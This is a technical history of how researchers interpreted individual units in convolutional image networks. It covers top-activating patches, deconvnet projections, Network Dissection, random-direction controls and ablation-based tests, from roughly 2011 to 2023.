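Le and colleagues say they used two methods because ranking can pick up noise and a computed search can get stuck on a minor peak. They cite Berkes and Wiskott, Erhan and colleagues, and their own earlier work for the computed search, which *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) later traced through much the same line of work. They cite nobody for the ranking and say only that a large test set makes it reliable for finding nearly optimal stimuli. The word "stimuli" and the hoped-for grandmother neuron come from neuroscience, but Le and colleagues do not present the ranked list as a method from that field.

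After presenting the pictures, they tested the unit's invariance. They shifted and rescaled ten faces, used ten sequences of heads turning in depth, and plotted the unit's average response against the amount of change. They judged the unit robust to all three changes. This supports the coverage claim, that the unit responds to faces in various positions, though ten faces are few and an average can hide faces that the unit misses. The tests do not show what else activates the unit.

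They also added classifiers to the network and trained all of its layers on labelled photographs. The network then reached 15.8% accuracy on 22,000 categories, up from the previous best of 9.3%. Because this training adjusted every layer, the gain does not show that the network used the face unit. AlexNet, which was trained on labelled photographs from the start, soon led most image researchers to adopt that approach instead.

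### Cats, with and without labels

The same procedure produced a unit for human bodies, with 76.7% accuracy, and one for cat faces, with 74.8%. Guessing would again have scored 64.8%. All the top images for the body unit are black and white, but this is not evidence about the unit because, as Le and colleagues point out, all the test images for bodies were black and white.

The cat unit became the best known. In *Using large-scale brain simulations for machine learning and A.I* (2012), a post on Google's blog, Jeff Dean and Andrew Ng compared the network to a "newborn brain" that watches YouTube for a week. They wrote that one of its neurons had "learned to respond strongly to pictures of... cats", although nobody had ever told the network what a cat was. This was true of the training, but the researchers used 10,000 pictures they knew to be cat faces to find the unit. The post omits both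 this detail and the unit's 74.8% accuracy.

Lee, Grosse and colleagues had already scored single units against labels in *Convolutional Deep Belief Networks for Scalable Unsupervised Learning of Hierarchical Representations* (2009), to show that higher layers were more specific to a category. The new step was using the labels to pick out one unit for display.

Coates, Karpathy and Ng, in *Emergence of Object-Selective Features in Unsupervised Feature Learning*, also chose their face units with labels, and say they used labels only "to probe the representation post hoc". But to find exemplars, they ranked the unlabelled YouTube patches on which they had trained the network. They estimated that far fewer than 0.1% of these patches contained a well-framed face. For one unit, virtually all of the strongly activating patches they displayed were faces, at many sizes and positions. This is much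 better evidence than Le and colleagues' 48 pictures, because the patches had played no part in choosing the unit and almost none of them would have been faces by chance.

That unit scored 80% on the labelled images, by a measure that combines precision and recall, while the best unit in the network scored 86%. Coates and colleagues found the displayed patches so good that they suspected the unit was better than its 80% score suggested. They may have been right, since the patches seemed to them more varied than the labelled faces. However, the score also falls when a unit misses faces, and missed faces cannot appear among the patches that activate it strongly.

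## Image patches and deconvolution, 2013

Coates and colleagues found convincing face patches in unlabelled images, but they used labels to decide which unit to display. Two papers posted in November 2013 dropped that step. Both studied image networks closely based on AlexNet, ranked parts of photographs by how strongly they activated a unit, and printed the top few in a layout that exemplar figures still follow.

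### A unit treated as an object detector

*Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation* (Girshick, Donahue and colleagues, 2013) describes R-CNN, a system that finds objects in photographs and draws a box around each one. A separate program first proposes about 2,000 rectangular regions per photograph that might contain an object. R-CNN stretches each region to 227 by 227 pixels, runs it through the network, and uses the resulting activations to score the region for each category, such as "dog". Many regions overlap, so several boxes around the same dog usually score high. R-CNN keeps the box with the highest score and discards those that overlap it too much, a step called non-maximum suppression.

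To see what the network had learned, they put a single unit through the same procedure, treating it "as if it were an object detector in its own right".

1. Take a large set of regions from photographs that the network has not trained on. They used about 10 million, from the whole test set of PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard benchmark for object detection.
2. Record the unit's activation for each region.
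3. Sort the regions from the highest activation to the lowest.
4. Go down the list and discard each region that overlaps too much with a higher-ranked one.
5. Print the regions at the top. The main text has 16 regions for each of six units, and an appendix has 24 for each of 20 units.

The usual measure of overlap between two regions A and B is

overlap(A, B) = area(A ∩ B) / area(A ∪ B).

Two boxes of 100 by 100 pixels, one shifted 20 pixels to the right, share 8,000 pixels and together cover 12,000, so their overlap is 0.67. Without step 4, nearly identical boxes around one dog could fill all 16 places. Step 4 makes the printed regions more varied, but it also means they are not strictly the 16 with the highest activations.

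The ranking added little work, because Girshick and colleagues had to run these regions through the network anyway to test R-CNN on the benchmark.

They evaluated their detectors much more strictly than the units. For each detector, they compared the ranking with labels and calculated its average precision, which is roughly the precision averaged over all levels of recall. On the 2010 edition of the benchmark, the mean over 20 categories was 53.7%, far above earlier systems. Even so, the top 16 boxes from many of these detectors would probably look almost flawless. They also charted which kinds of mistake appeared further down the detectors' rankings. They calculated no average precision for units, because a unit has no official category to compare it with, so their figures don't show how far down a unit's ranking other things begin to appear.

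### The receptive field of a convolutional unit

The units in these figures come from pool5, the max-pooled output of the network's fifth and last convolutional layer. Max pooling keeps only the largest activation in each small neighbourhood. Pool5 has 256 channels, and each applies the same function at 6 by 6 positions, so the layer has 9,216 outputs but only 256 different functions.

Hartline had to map a fibre's receptive field with a spot of light. For a convolutional unit, the receptive field follows from the design of the network. Suppose that neighbouring outputs of one layer are j pixels apart in the image, and that each has a receptive field r pixels wide. If a unit in the next layer combines k neighbouring outputs in each direction, its receptive field is

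r + (k − 1) j

pixels wide. The spacing j then grows by a factor equal to the next layer's step size. For AlexNet this gives:

| Stage | Window (k) | Step | Receptive field, in pixels | Spacing (j), in pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution 1 | 11 | 4 | 11 | 4 |
| Pooling | 3 | 2 | 19 | 8 |
| Convolution 2 | 5 | 1 | 51 | 8 |
| Pooling | 3 | 2 | 67 | 16 |
| Convolution 3 | 3 | 1 | 99 | 16 |
| Convolution 4 | 3 | 1 | 131 | 16 |
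| Convolution 5 | 3 | 1 | 163 | 16 |
| Pooling (pool5) | 3 | 2 | 195 | 32 |

Girshick and colleagues give the same figure, 195 by 195 pixels. For a unit near the edge of the input, part of that square falls outside the image, so the unit depends on a smaller area.

A white outline marks the receptive field on each printed region. Nothing outside it can have affected the activation, so a reader can rule out some explanations with certainty. In a high layer, however, the outline excludes little. A central pool5 unit's receptive field covers about 74% of its input, enough to include a dog, its collar and the lawn behind it.

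### Several patterns in one list

Among the six units in the main text, Girshick and colleagues identified detectors for human faces, text, red blobs, and triangular structures with windows. They wrote that another unit "fires on dog faces and dot arrays". The figure's caption mentions only the dot arrays, as an example of a texture. A dog's eyes and nose are also dark dots on a lighter background, so the 16 regions don't show whether the unit is polysemantic or responds to a single pattern.

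"Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation" treats individual pool5 units as object detectors, but its conclusion about the whole layer is more cautious. It suggests that the layer combines a small number of units tuned to object classes with a distributed representation of shape, texture, colour and material, which later layers could assemble into many combinations. On the PASCAL VOC 2007 benchmark, detectors that used all 9,216 pool5 outputs scored 47.3%, and detectors that used the output after two further layers scored 54.2%. The pool5 score shows that the layer as a whole carries a lot of information about objects, but not how much any single unit contributes.

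Girshick and colleagues called their method "non-parametric". A parametric method chooses a form in advance, such as a template or a bell curve, and summarizes the data by the few numbers that make that form fit best. A non-parametric method uses the data without assuming such a form. Girshick and colleagues avoided averaging a unit's top regions into one picture "in order to see different visual modes". Averaging would treat one picture as representative of the unit, but an average of dog faces and dot arrays would look like neither. Showing the regions separately reveals every part of a mixture only if all the parts rank near the top.

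### Nine patches and nine projections

In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) trained their own version of AlexNet on ImageNet and found each channel's nine strongest activations across the 50,000 validation images. For a random selection of channels in layers 2 to 5, they printed the image patch that produced each activation next to a "projection", a computed picture of the structure within the patch that activated the channel. Random selection is less likely than choosing by eye to show only the clearest channels.

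Zeiler and Fergus printed nine activations instead of one to show which changes in the image a channel tolerates. They complained that activation maximization reveals nothing about this, and they thought the curvature method of Le's 2010 paper could not capture the complicated invariances of higher layers because it assumes that activation falls off quadratically around the best image. Showing real patches requires no such assumption, so they claimed "a non-parametric view of invariance". If nine dogs in nine poses all rank near the top, the channel evidently tolerates those changes of pose, but the patches do not show which changes it fails to tolerate.

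Zeiler and Fergus found that layer 2 responded to corners and combinations of edges and colours, layer 3 to textures such as mesh, layer 4 to dog faces and birds' legs, and layer 5 to whole objects in varied poses, such as keyboards and dogs.

They also followed the strongest activation of some channels through training. The picture for a channel sometimes changed abruptly because a different image had become the one that activated it most. If two images activate a channel almost equally, a small change in the weights can swap their order, and someone who looked only at the top image could conclude that the channel now detects something else.

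### The deconvnet, step by step

Zeiler and Fergus computed the projections with a deconvolutional network, or deconvnet, which runs the steps of the original network in reverse. Zeiler, Taylor and Fergus had earlier used deconvnets to learn features without labels, but here the deconvnet reuses the original network's trained filters and needs no training of its own.

1. Run the image through the network. At each max pooling step, store the position of the largest activation in each neighbourhood. Zeiler and Fergus call these stored positions switches.
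2. In the layer of interest, set every activation to zero except the one to be explained.
3. Undo the pooling by putting each value back at its stored position, with zeros everywhere else.
4. Rectify, which means setting negative values to zero.
5. Apply the transposed filters. Each remaining value adds a copy of its filter, multiplied by that value, to the layer below.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 for each layer down to the pixels.

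This invented example uses a strip of five pixels with brightness (1, 1, 4, 4, 5). The only filter subtracts each pixel from its right-hand neighbour, so it responds to a step from dark to light. Pooling keeps the larger of the first two outputs, P₁, and the larger of the last two, P₂. A unit in the next layer computes 2P₁ − P₂, so a step on the left raises its activation and a step on the right lowers it.

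| Stage | Values |
|---|---|
| Pixels | (1, 1, 4, 4, 5) |
| Filter outputs | (0, 3, 0, 1) |
| After pooling | P₁ = 3, from position 2; P₂ = 1, from position 4 |
| Unit's activation | 2 × 3 − 1 = 5 |
| Back through the unit's weights | (10, −5) |
| Pooling undone | (0, 10, 0, −5) |
| Rectified | (0, 10, 0, 0) |
| Back through the filter | (0, −10, 10, 0, 0) |

The projection has a dark second pixel beside a bright third one, where the strip rises from 1 to 4. It shows the reader which part of the strip produced the activation.

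The projection omits the small step on the right, which reduced the activation, because rectifying removed the −5. The derivative of the activation with respect to the pixels, (0, −2, 2, 1, −1), does show that brightening the last pixel would lower the activation. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* points out that computing a deconvnet projection is equivalent to computing this derivative, except in how it handles rectification. In the 2014 version of their paper, Zeiler and Fergus report that they also tried rectifying as the derivative does, and that the pictures were much less clear. They preferred their own rule because its pictures were clearer, although it hides whatever suppresses a unit.

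The stored positions also carry the edge's exact location from the image into the projection, although the unit's activation does not reflect it. If the strip is (1, 4, 4, 4, 5), the activation is again 5, because pooling discards the exact position of the step within the left half. But the projection is now (−10, 10, 0, 0, 0), with the edge one pixel further to the left.

### Grass behind the objects

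The best example of the projections' usefulness is a channel in layer 5 whose nine patches seem to have little in common. According to Zeiler and Fergus, the projections show that the channel responds to the grass in the background, not to the objects in the foreground. With the patches alone, a reader would probably have looked for a link between the objects or given up on the channel. Erhan and colleagues had worried about this problem.

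"Grass" is still a hypothesis until someone changes the grass and measures the activation. Zeiler and Fergus report a test of this kind for other channels. They slid a grey square across a photograph and, at each position, recorded the total activation of the channel in layer 5 that had responded most strongly to the uncovered photograph. They also recorded the probability that the network gave to the correct label. They show three photographs:

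| Photograph | What the strongest channel picks out | What the network's answer depends on most |
|---|---|---|
| A Pomeranian with a ball | The dog's face | The dog's face |
| A car | Text on the car | The wheel |
| A scene with several objects, including a dog | Faces | The dog |

When the square covered the structure in the projection, the channel's activation fell sharply. Zeiler and Fergus concluded that this validated their other projections. The test is good evidence for these three channels, because it changes the image itself and measures the activation without using the deconvnet, but it is weaker evidence for the hundreds of others. Zeiler and Fergus do not report covering the grass.

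The table also shows that in two of the three photographs, the most active channel picked out something other than what the network's answer mainly depended on. In one, the channel responded to text, but the network relied more on the wheel, which a neat set of exemplars for that channel would not have revealed. When the square hid the Pomeranian's face but not the ball, the network's answer changed to "tennis ball".

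### Repairing the first two layers

Zeiler and Fergus also used their pictures to improve AlexNet. In its first layer they saw filters for very coarse and very fine patterns but few for anything in between. The projections from its second layer contained aliasing, which is false patterns that arise from sampling an image too sparsely. Zeiler and Fergus attributed the aliasing to the first layer's step of four pixels. They reduced the step to two pixels and the first-layer filters from 11 by 11 pixels to 7 by 7.

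The pictures of the new network were cleaner, and it was more accurate. The usual measure was top-5 error, the share of images whose correct label is not among the network's five best guesses. On the validation images, it was 18.1% for their copy of AlexNet and 16.5% for the new network. Combining several networks lowered it to 14.8% on the test images, which they reported as the best published result at the time.

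The improvement suggests that they had diagnosed a real fault. It is unclear how much each change contributed, because they tested the two together and their network also had denser connections than AlexNet in layers 3 to 5. The improvement is also not evidence that "dog faces" is the right description of a channel in layer 4, because they based the changes on pictures of the lowest two layers, and first-layer filters need no exemplars.

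### How much of a projection comes from the image

Later studies found that deconvnet projections depend much more on the photograph than their crispness suggests. In *Striving for Simplicity* (2014), Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues built a network without pooling, so it had no positions to store and the deconvnet could work without a photograph. This produced clear patterns for the lowest three layers but no sharp, recognizable structure for higher ones. They suggested that a higher unit tolerates so much variation that no single image can represent everything that activates it, and that a sensible picture has to start from a particular photograph. They also wrote that a deconvnet that uses stored positions does not directly show learned features.

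Their own alternative, guided backpropagation, combines the deconvnet's rule for rectification with the one used in ordinary backpropagation. It passes a value down only if the value is positive and the unit it passes through was active for that photograph. This produced sharper pictures, which they showed for the ten patches that activated each channel most.

Two years later, in *Salient deconvolutional networks*, Mahendran and Vedaldi tested how much a projection depends on the chosen unit. They ran a photograph through AlexNet, kept the stored positions, and started the projection from the most active unit, from another unit chosen at random, and from a random mixture of all the units in the layer. The pictures barely differed, especially in the deepest layers. If a projection described the unit, changing the unit should have changed the picture. They concluded that such projections are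 poor direct descriptions of individual units.

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, explained why a network can return the photograph whatever the unit. Take a patch y and a filter w whose weights are random, independent and normally distributed, with mean zero and standard deviation c. Average w over all such filters, but count it as zero whenever it responds negatively to y. The result is

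E[ w · 1(w · y > 0) ] = (c / √(2π)) · y / ‖y‖.

The average of many random filters that respond positively to a patch y is a scaled copy of y, because the filters all point partly in y's direction and their other components cancel out. Adding up such filters for every patch therefore roughly reproduces the image. In a deconvnet, the stored positions mostly determine which filters are selected, because the largest filter output in a pooling neighbourhood is usually positive.

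Their experiments supported this. In a small network with random weights and no pooling, the deconvnet turned a photograph of a tabby cat into noise. When they added pooling, the cat became recognizable. A deep random network reproduced the cat in fine detail, although it had learned nothing. A trained network filtered out some parts of the photograph, but which parts hardly depended on the category from which they started the projection. When they altered a photograph of a panda very slightly so that the network classified it as a busby, a tall fur hat, the projection stayed almost the same.

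These results do not prove that the grass projection was wrong. Nie and colleagues started from the network's final category outputs, not from its middle channels. Mahendran and Vedaldi could not obtain Zeiler and Fergus's network, and the deconvnet pictures they made from standard networks were less sharp than the original pictures. Projecting the same nine patches from a different channel would be a simple control. If the grass stood out again, the emphasis would come from the photographs. Zeiler and Fergus report no such control, so the occlusion tests remain the better evidence that a projection marks the right part of a patch.

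The objection does not apply to the patches themselves. As Mahendran and Vedaldi note, a photograph that strongly activates a unit represents that unit before anyone applies a deconvnet to it. The network's activations determine which nine patches rank highest, so a misleading projection cannot change the selection.

### Where the ranking step came from

Neither paper cites neuroscience as a source for ranking. Girshick and colleagues mention the brain only in their introduction, where they compare older hand-designed image features to complex cells and describe an early biologically inspired network. They cite nobody for the ranking method and call it their own proposal. Its parts all come from object detection: region proposals, detector scores, sorting and non-maximum suppression.

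Zeiler and Fergus use more of the language of physiology, writing of "stimuli" that "excite" a channel and of an "optimal stimulus". They cite Berkes and Wiskott, whose paper treats mathematical functions as receptive fields, as the source of the curvature method but not of ranking. For displaying strongly activating patches, the 2013 version credits a paper published the previous month by Donahue and colleagues. The 2014 version instead credits a paper by Girshick and colleagues, including Donahue. Neither paper cites the 2011 study of the face and cat units, which had already printed a unit's top-ranked test images.

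The documented origin of this version of the method is therefore object detection. Neither paper connects the display of units with image retrieval, though the two are clearly related, since a retrieval system also sorts pictures by a score and shows the best matches. Girshick and colleagues did use image matching, but only to look for duplicates between their data sets. Missing citations do not rule out an influence from neuroscience. Words such as "fires" and "stimulus" were common among network researchers by 2013, and people can pick up a practice along with its vocabulary without knowing where it began.

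### Why the format spread

Other researchers soon used the same kind of figure. *Do More Dropouts in Pool5 Feature Maps for Better Object Detection* (2014) follows the R-CNN display, except that it takes the highest activation over four central positions in a channel instead of reading a single position. *Quantifying Interpretations of Deep Visual Representations* describes finding image patches that maximize a unit's activation as one of the main earlier ways to interpret a network, and cites Zeiler and Fergus. Batra's slides for a Georgia Tech course list "maximally activating patches" among standard visualization methods.

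Much of the appeal was probably practical, because the ranking needs no labels. Le and colleagues used labels to find their face unit, so they could search only for categories they had thought of beforehand. A ranked list can turn up dot arrays or specular reflections, which few people would have thought to label. A reader still does the labelling afterwards, by eye, from 9 or 16 pictures.

Ranking also requires only recorded activations, so it works for any kind of unit and needs no assumption about the form of the pattern or the design of the network. Activation maximization, by contrast, required constraints to keep its pictures recognizable, and the deconvnet stopped working in the higher layers when Springenberg and colleagues removed pooling.

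A single pass over the images also yields the activations of every unit, so ranking all 256 channels of a layer takes little more effort than ranking one. Nine small patches fit in a square the size of a postage stamp, and Zeiler and Fergus fitted samples from all five convolutional layers into one figure. Readers recognize nine dog faces immediately, but they would have to study a tuning curve or histogram, which would take up about as much room.

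The compact layout left no room for mid-ranked images or images that failed to activate the unit. But Girshick and colleagues printed each region's activation in their appendix, as a fraction of the highest in its channel, so a reader can check how quickly the values fall within the top 24. Researchers also began to reintroduce labels at a later stage. *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (2014) marks the part of each image where a pool5 unit's activation exceeds a threshold, and tests the units on photographs in which people had already outlined and named the objects.

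## From looking at top images to scoring units, 2013 to 2021

A month after Girshick's and Zeiler's groups posted their figures in November 2013, *Intriguing properties of neural networks* questioned what such figures can show. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) ranked images by random mixtures of units and found that the top images looked as coherent as those for single units. Three of the co-authors, Erhan, Goodfellow and Fergus, had themselves worked on ways of finding out what activates a unit.

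### Random directions

Let φ(x) be the list of activations in one layer for an image x. Ranking images by unit i means reading off the i-th number in that list, which is the same as taking the dot product of the list with e_i, a list that has a 1 in position i and zeros everywhere else. The top image is then

x′ = arg max ⟨φ(x), e_i⟩, over all x in the probe set.

Szegedy and colleagues replaced e_i with v, a list of random weights, so that the score became a weighted sum of all the units in the layer:

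x′ = arg max ⟨φ(x), v⟩.

In a space with one axis per unit, φ(x) is a point, e_i points along an axis, and v points in a random direction between the axes.

Szegedy and colleagues compared the top images for single units with those for random directions, in a network trained on handwritten digits and in AlexNet, using images that the networks had not trained on. The top digits for one unit shared a round stroke at the bottom, and those for one random direction shared a round stroke at the top. In AlexNet, the top photographs for both units and random directions also looked meaningful. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that the meaning lies in the space of activations as a whole. They wrote that anyone who inspects units one by one assumes that the units form a "distinguished basis", a set of directions that is better than others for finding meaning. They linked this habit to traditional computer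 vision, where engineers design each feature and can often interpret it alone, such as a colour histogram.

The random directions are a control that the earlier exemplar figures lacked. If random directions also produce rows of images that share a theme, such a row is no evidence that a unit is dedicated to that theme. But Szegedy and colleagues judged the rows by eye and gave no score that would show whether the units' rows were slightly or even much more consistent.

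Top images that all show the same thing can also come from a direction that responds to several things. Suppose that unit A outputs up to 10 for dogs, unit B outputs up to 10 for wheels, and no image contains both. In the direction 0.8A + 0.6B, the highest-scoring dog scores 8 and the highest-scoring wheel scores 6. If at least nine dogs activate A above 7.5, the top nine images are all dogs, even though the direction responds to wheels three-quarters as strongly as it does to dogs. A researcher has to look further down the ranking to distinguish this direction from unit A.

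### Sixty images and a label

A year later, *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* relied on paid workers, rather than the researchers themselves, to inspect the top images. The study compared two networks that shared AlexNet's design. One was trained to name the objects in ImageNet, and the other to sort 2.4 million photographs into 205 kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and art galleries.

Before showing anyone the images, the researchers worked out which part of each image affected the unit. They made about 5,000 copies of each top-ranked image, covered a different small patch in each copy, and recorded how much the unit's activation changed. They then averaged the results over each unit's top images. A pool5 unit can in principle depend on a square 195 pixels wide, about three-quarters of the input's area, but in the scene network the effective width averaged 72 pixels, about a tenth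 of the area. The outline around an exemplar can therefore exclude much more of the image than Girshick and colleagues' outlines did.

The workers then saw the 60 images that activated a unit most, cropped to the regions that caused the activation. They described the common theme in their own words, marked the images that did not fit it, and assigned the theme to one of six levels, from simple colours to whole scenes. They could submit an answer only after marking three planted images that did not belong. A unit's precision was the share of images that fitted the worker's label. About 60% of the units in each layer had a precision above 75%. Labels in the early layers were mostly colours and simple patterns, while objects were more common in the late layers, especially in the scene network, which was trained without object labels.

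This procedure yields a number that can be compared across layers and networks, where earlier figures gave only an impression. However, the workers labelled only units. The top 60 images for a random direction might have earned similar scores, so the study did not answer Szegedy and colleagues. The precision score also covers only the top 60 images, so it has the same limitation as the 9/9 score for the invented "years" unit, though it uses more examples.

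### How Network Dissection scores a unit

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) automated the labelling. It merged several collections of photographs in which people had outlined and named things pixel by pixel into a probe set called Broden, with labels for objects, parts of objects, materials, textures, scenes and colours. The method scores every unit on how well its activations outline each concept.

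1. Run all the images through the network and record unit k's activation, a_k, at every position.
2. Find the threshold T_k that only the top 0.5% of these activations exceed, so that P(a_k > T_k) = 0.005.
3. Enlarge each grid of activations to the size of the labelled image, estimating the values between grid points, and mark every pixel where the result is at least T_k. Call the marked region M_k(x).
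4. For each concept c, compare M_k(x) with L_c(x), the region that people labelled as c, by calculating the intersection over union (IoU):

IoU(k, c) = Σ |M_k(x) ∩ L_c(x)| / Σ |M_k(x) ∪ L_c(x)|.

5. Label the unit with its highest-scoring concept, and count it as a detector if that score is above 0.04.

The vertical bars count pixels, and the sums run over all images that have labels of the same type as c, such as objects. Girshick and colleagues used the same ratio for overlapping boxes, but here the pixels of all the images go into a single fraction.

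In an invented example, 1,000 images of 100 by 100 pixels contain 10 million pixels. The unit's marked regions cover 0.5% of those pixels, or 50,000, and lamps cover 60,000. If the two overlap on 10,000 pixels, their union is 50,000 + 60,000 − 10,000 = 100,000 pixels, and the IoU is 10,000 / 100,000 = 0.10. The table gives the IoU for other overlaps.

| Overlap, in pixels | IoU | Share of marked pixels that show a lamp | Share of lamp pixels that the unit marks |
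|---|---|---|---|
| 300 (expected by chance) | 0.003 | 0.6% | 0.5% |
| 4,231 | 0.04 | 8.5% | 7.1% |
| 10,000 | 0.10 | 20% | 17% |
| 50,000 (the most possible) | 0.83 | 100% | 83% |

At the cutoff of 0.04, more than nine-tenths of what the unit marks is something other than a lamp, and the unit misses more than nine-tenths of the lamp pixels, so calling it a "lamp detector" is generous. But the overlap is 14 times what chance would produce, and a convolutional unit can't trace an outline precisely. The last convolutional layer of AlexNet has a grid of only 13 by 13 positions, so even a perfect lamp unit would mark coarse blobs that extend past the lamp's edges. Bau and colleagues report that other cutoffs changed the number of detectors but not the order in which networks ranked.

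Because each unit marks a fixed 0.5% of the pixels, no unit can pass for a concept that covers more than 12.5% of them or less than 0.02%. If sky covered a fifth of all pixels, for example, a unit that marked only sky would score 0.5/20, or 0.025, and fail. Bau and colleagues point out that a unit also scores badly if it responds to something absent from Broden.

Network Dissection still discards 99.5% of the activations, but it keeps much more than a list of exemplars does. With a 13 by 13 grid and some 60,000 images, the top 0.5% is about 51,000 positions. The IoU also falls when the unit misses labelled pixels, so it partly measures coverage, which a list of top images cannot.

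Bau and colleagues used exemplars to check the labels, showing raters 15 top-activating patches per unit and asking whether a phrase described most of them. For units in the fifth convolutional layer that people could interpret, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of the labels that other people had written. In the first layer, they accepted 37% and 82%. The automatic labels did worse there because Broden had too few words for simple patterns. One unit that a person had labelled "horizontal lines" received the automatic label "crosswalk". The raters could confirm only that a label suited a unit's top-activating patches, which is a weaker claim than the one IoU tests.

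### Rotating the units

An automatic score let Bau and colleagues test Szegedy and colleagues' objection numerically. They took the activations f(x) of the 256 units in the fifth convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained on scenes and multiplied them by Q, a random rotation of the 256-dimensional space. Each number in Qf(x) is a random mixture of the original units' activations.

The rotation loses no information. If g stands for the rest of the network, then

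g(Qᵀ(Qf(x))) = g(f(x)),

so a network that first undoes the rotation gives exactly the same answers as before. If units are no more meaningful than random directions, the rotated layer should contain about as many concept detectors as the original. It contained 80% fewer distinct ones, and partial rotations produced smaller losses.

This is good evidence that the units of that layer match Broden's concepts better than random mixtures do, but it does not show that Szegedy and colleagues misjudged their rows of images. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), a longer account of the method, compares the best single unit for each of five concepts with the best rotated direction. For most concepts, the unit's top patches also look better. For heads, the patches from the rotated direction look highly consistent, and only the IoU over the whole data set shows that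 the match is worse. The two results are compatible because exemplars can look equally good for a unit and a random direction that differ further down the ranking.

A fifth of the detectors remained after the rotation, so some random directions do line up with a concept. Because the rotated network classifies just as well as the original, Bau and colleagues concluded that a layer can be useful even if its individual units are not interpretable.

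### Deleting selective units

An IoU score describes what a unit responds to and leaves open whether the network uses the unit. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested this by ablation, which means fixing a unit's activation, here at zero, and measuring how much worse the network performs. They compared the damage with an index of the unit's selectivity that they modelled on those used in neuroscience:

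selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest).

Here μ_max is the unit's average activation for the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its average for all other classes. A unit that averages 9 for butterflies and 1 for everything else scores 0.8.

Morcos and colleagues tested whether deleting more selective units does more damage to a network. In a small network for handwritten digits, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from deleting it was only 0.095. In a convolutional network for small photographs it was −0.428, so the more selective units tended to matter less, mainly in the early layers. In a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet, deleting selective units did no more harm than deleting unselective ones. The team warned that methods based on highly selective units or on optimal inputs "may be misleading".

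The warning is reasonable, but the experiment does not test most of the labels that people infer from exemplars. Morcos and colleagues measured selectivity for the network's output classes, and they say the result may not apply to other features. A unit that detects curves would probably have a low selectivity index, because plates, wheels and snakes all have curves.

Measuring the damage across all classes can also hide a unit's role. If a network has 1,000 equally common classes and one of them depends entirely on a single unit, deleting that unit lowers overall accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) measured the effect on each class separately. According to *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (Barrett, Morcos and Macke, 2018), it found a significant but weak correlation, with a magnitude of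 about 0.22, between a unit's selectivity and the damage to the worst-affected class. Some highly selective units were critical for one class, but many were unimportant.

In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020), Bau's group later ablated units it had labelled by dissection. *Neuron Interpretation* (Feucht and Bau, 2024) reports that removing one "snow" unit from a scene classifier lowered its accuracy on ski resorts by 9 to 10%. In a network that generates pictures of churches, switching off 20 "tree" units removed more than half of the tree pixels. These tests come much closer to establishing that the network uses a unit for what its label describes, because the experimenters predicted from the label what would go wrong and then checked it.

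### Measures that include the rest of the images

Gale and colleagues, who described the monarch butterfly unit, applied several measures to thousands of AlexNet units and got very different results. Of 2,239 units in the second-to-last layer, 1,487 scored above 0.9 on Morcos's index, but only 14 had a precision above 0.9 among their top 60 images.

They also measured what percentage of a class's images activated a unit more strongly than every image from any other class. The highest score in the study was 8%, for another monarch butterfly unit. Its precision was 97% in its top 60 images, yet at least one image of something else activated it more strongly than 92% of the monarchs did. Because a single image from another class can greatly lower the score, this test suits the claim that a unit is a grandmother cell but is too strict for most other claims.

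A second measure sets the threshold where the unit best separates a class from the rest. Even at that threshold, at least 96% of the images above it belonged to other classes, for every unit. This is partly because the average class makes up only about 0.1% of the images. If a unit responded to every member of a class and to just 3% of all other images, about 97% of the images it responded to would come from other classes. The result shows that the monarch unit doesn't respond only to monarchs, but it doesn't show that the unit's link with monarchs is weak.

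Gale and colleagues also looked at three units with the highest Network Dissection scores for "bus" in two newer networks. On average, buses activated these units more than other things did, but none of the three reached a precision of 75% in its top 60 images, and one had no buses among them. The comparison is slightly unfair, because they gave each ImageNet photograph a single label, while Network Dissection had scored the units on outlined regions of other pictures. Still, a reader who knew only that a unit was the best bus detector in its network would expect to see a bus among its top images.

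The same study asked participants whether panels of 100 images, produced for one unit by activation maximization, showed a common object. At least 80% of participants said yes for 59% of the output units, but for only 4% of the units in the last convolutional layer and 3% in the layer after it. For those few units in the two earlier layers, the object that people named matched the class of the unit's top-ranked photograph in only 34% and 23% of cases, respectively. Computed images and top-ranked photographs, the two most popular ways of showing a unit's preferred input, therefore often suggested different labels.

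### Claims that could turn out false

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, argued that the underlying problem was a lack of falsifiable claims. They listed three assumptions encouraged by a picture of the input that most activates a unit: that the picture represents what the unit does, that the unit is responsible for a definite part of the task, and that the unit is typical of the network. The existence of such an input supports none of these assumptions, because any ranking of inputs puts something first.

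For the first assumption, Leavitt and Morcos borrow an example from Ferenc Huszár. The computed optimum for a unit that responds to random noise may be a plain grey square, because grey is the average of all noise, but the images that actually activate the unit look like television static. This favours ranked exemplars over computed images, since a ranking of real inputs would show the static. Leavitt and Morcos also want researchers to show where the chosen examples lie in the whole distribution.

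They also revise one weak claim, that feature-selective units are the foundation of a network's function, in steps to make it falsifiable. The first revision is that such units exist, which is testable but shows little. The second is that deleting them lowers accuracy. The strongest version applies to a specific feature, such as curves. Deleting curve-selective units should lower accuracy on round objects in proportion to the units' selectivity. This version also includes a competing hypothesis, that the network relies on mixtures of units. In that case, removing a curve direction that isn't aligned with any one unit should do more damage than removing any single unit.

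Deletion is a limited test because it disturbs a network that was trained with the unit in place. In *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020), the same two researchers instead penalized class selectivity during training. Networks trained this way largely did as well as others, and sometimes better, so class-selective units were evidently unnecessary. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) later qualified this with evidence that class selectivity matters early in training.

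### The case for curve detectors

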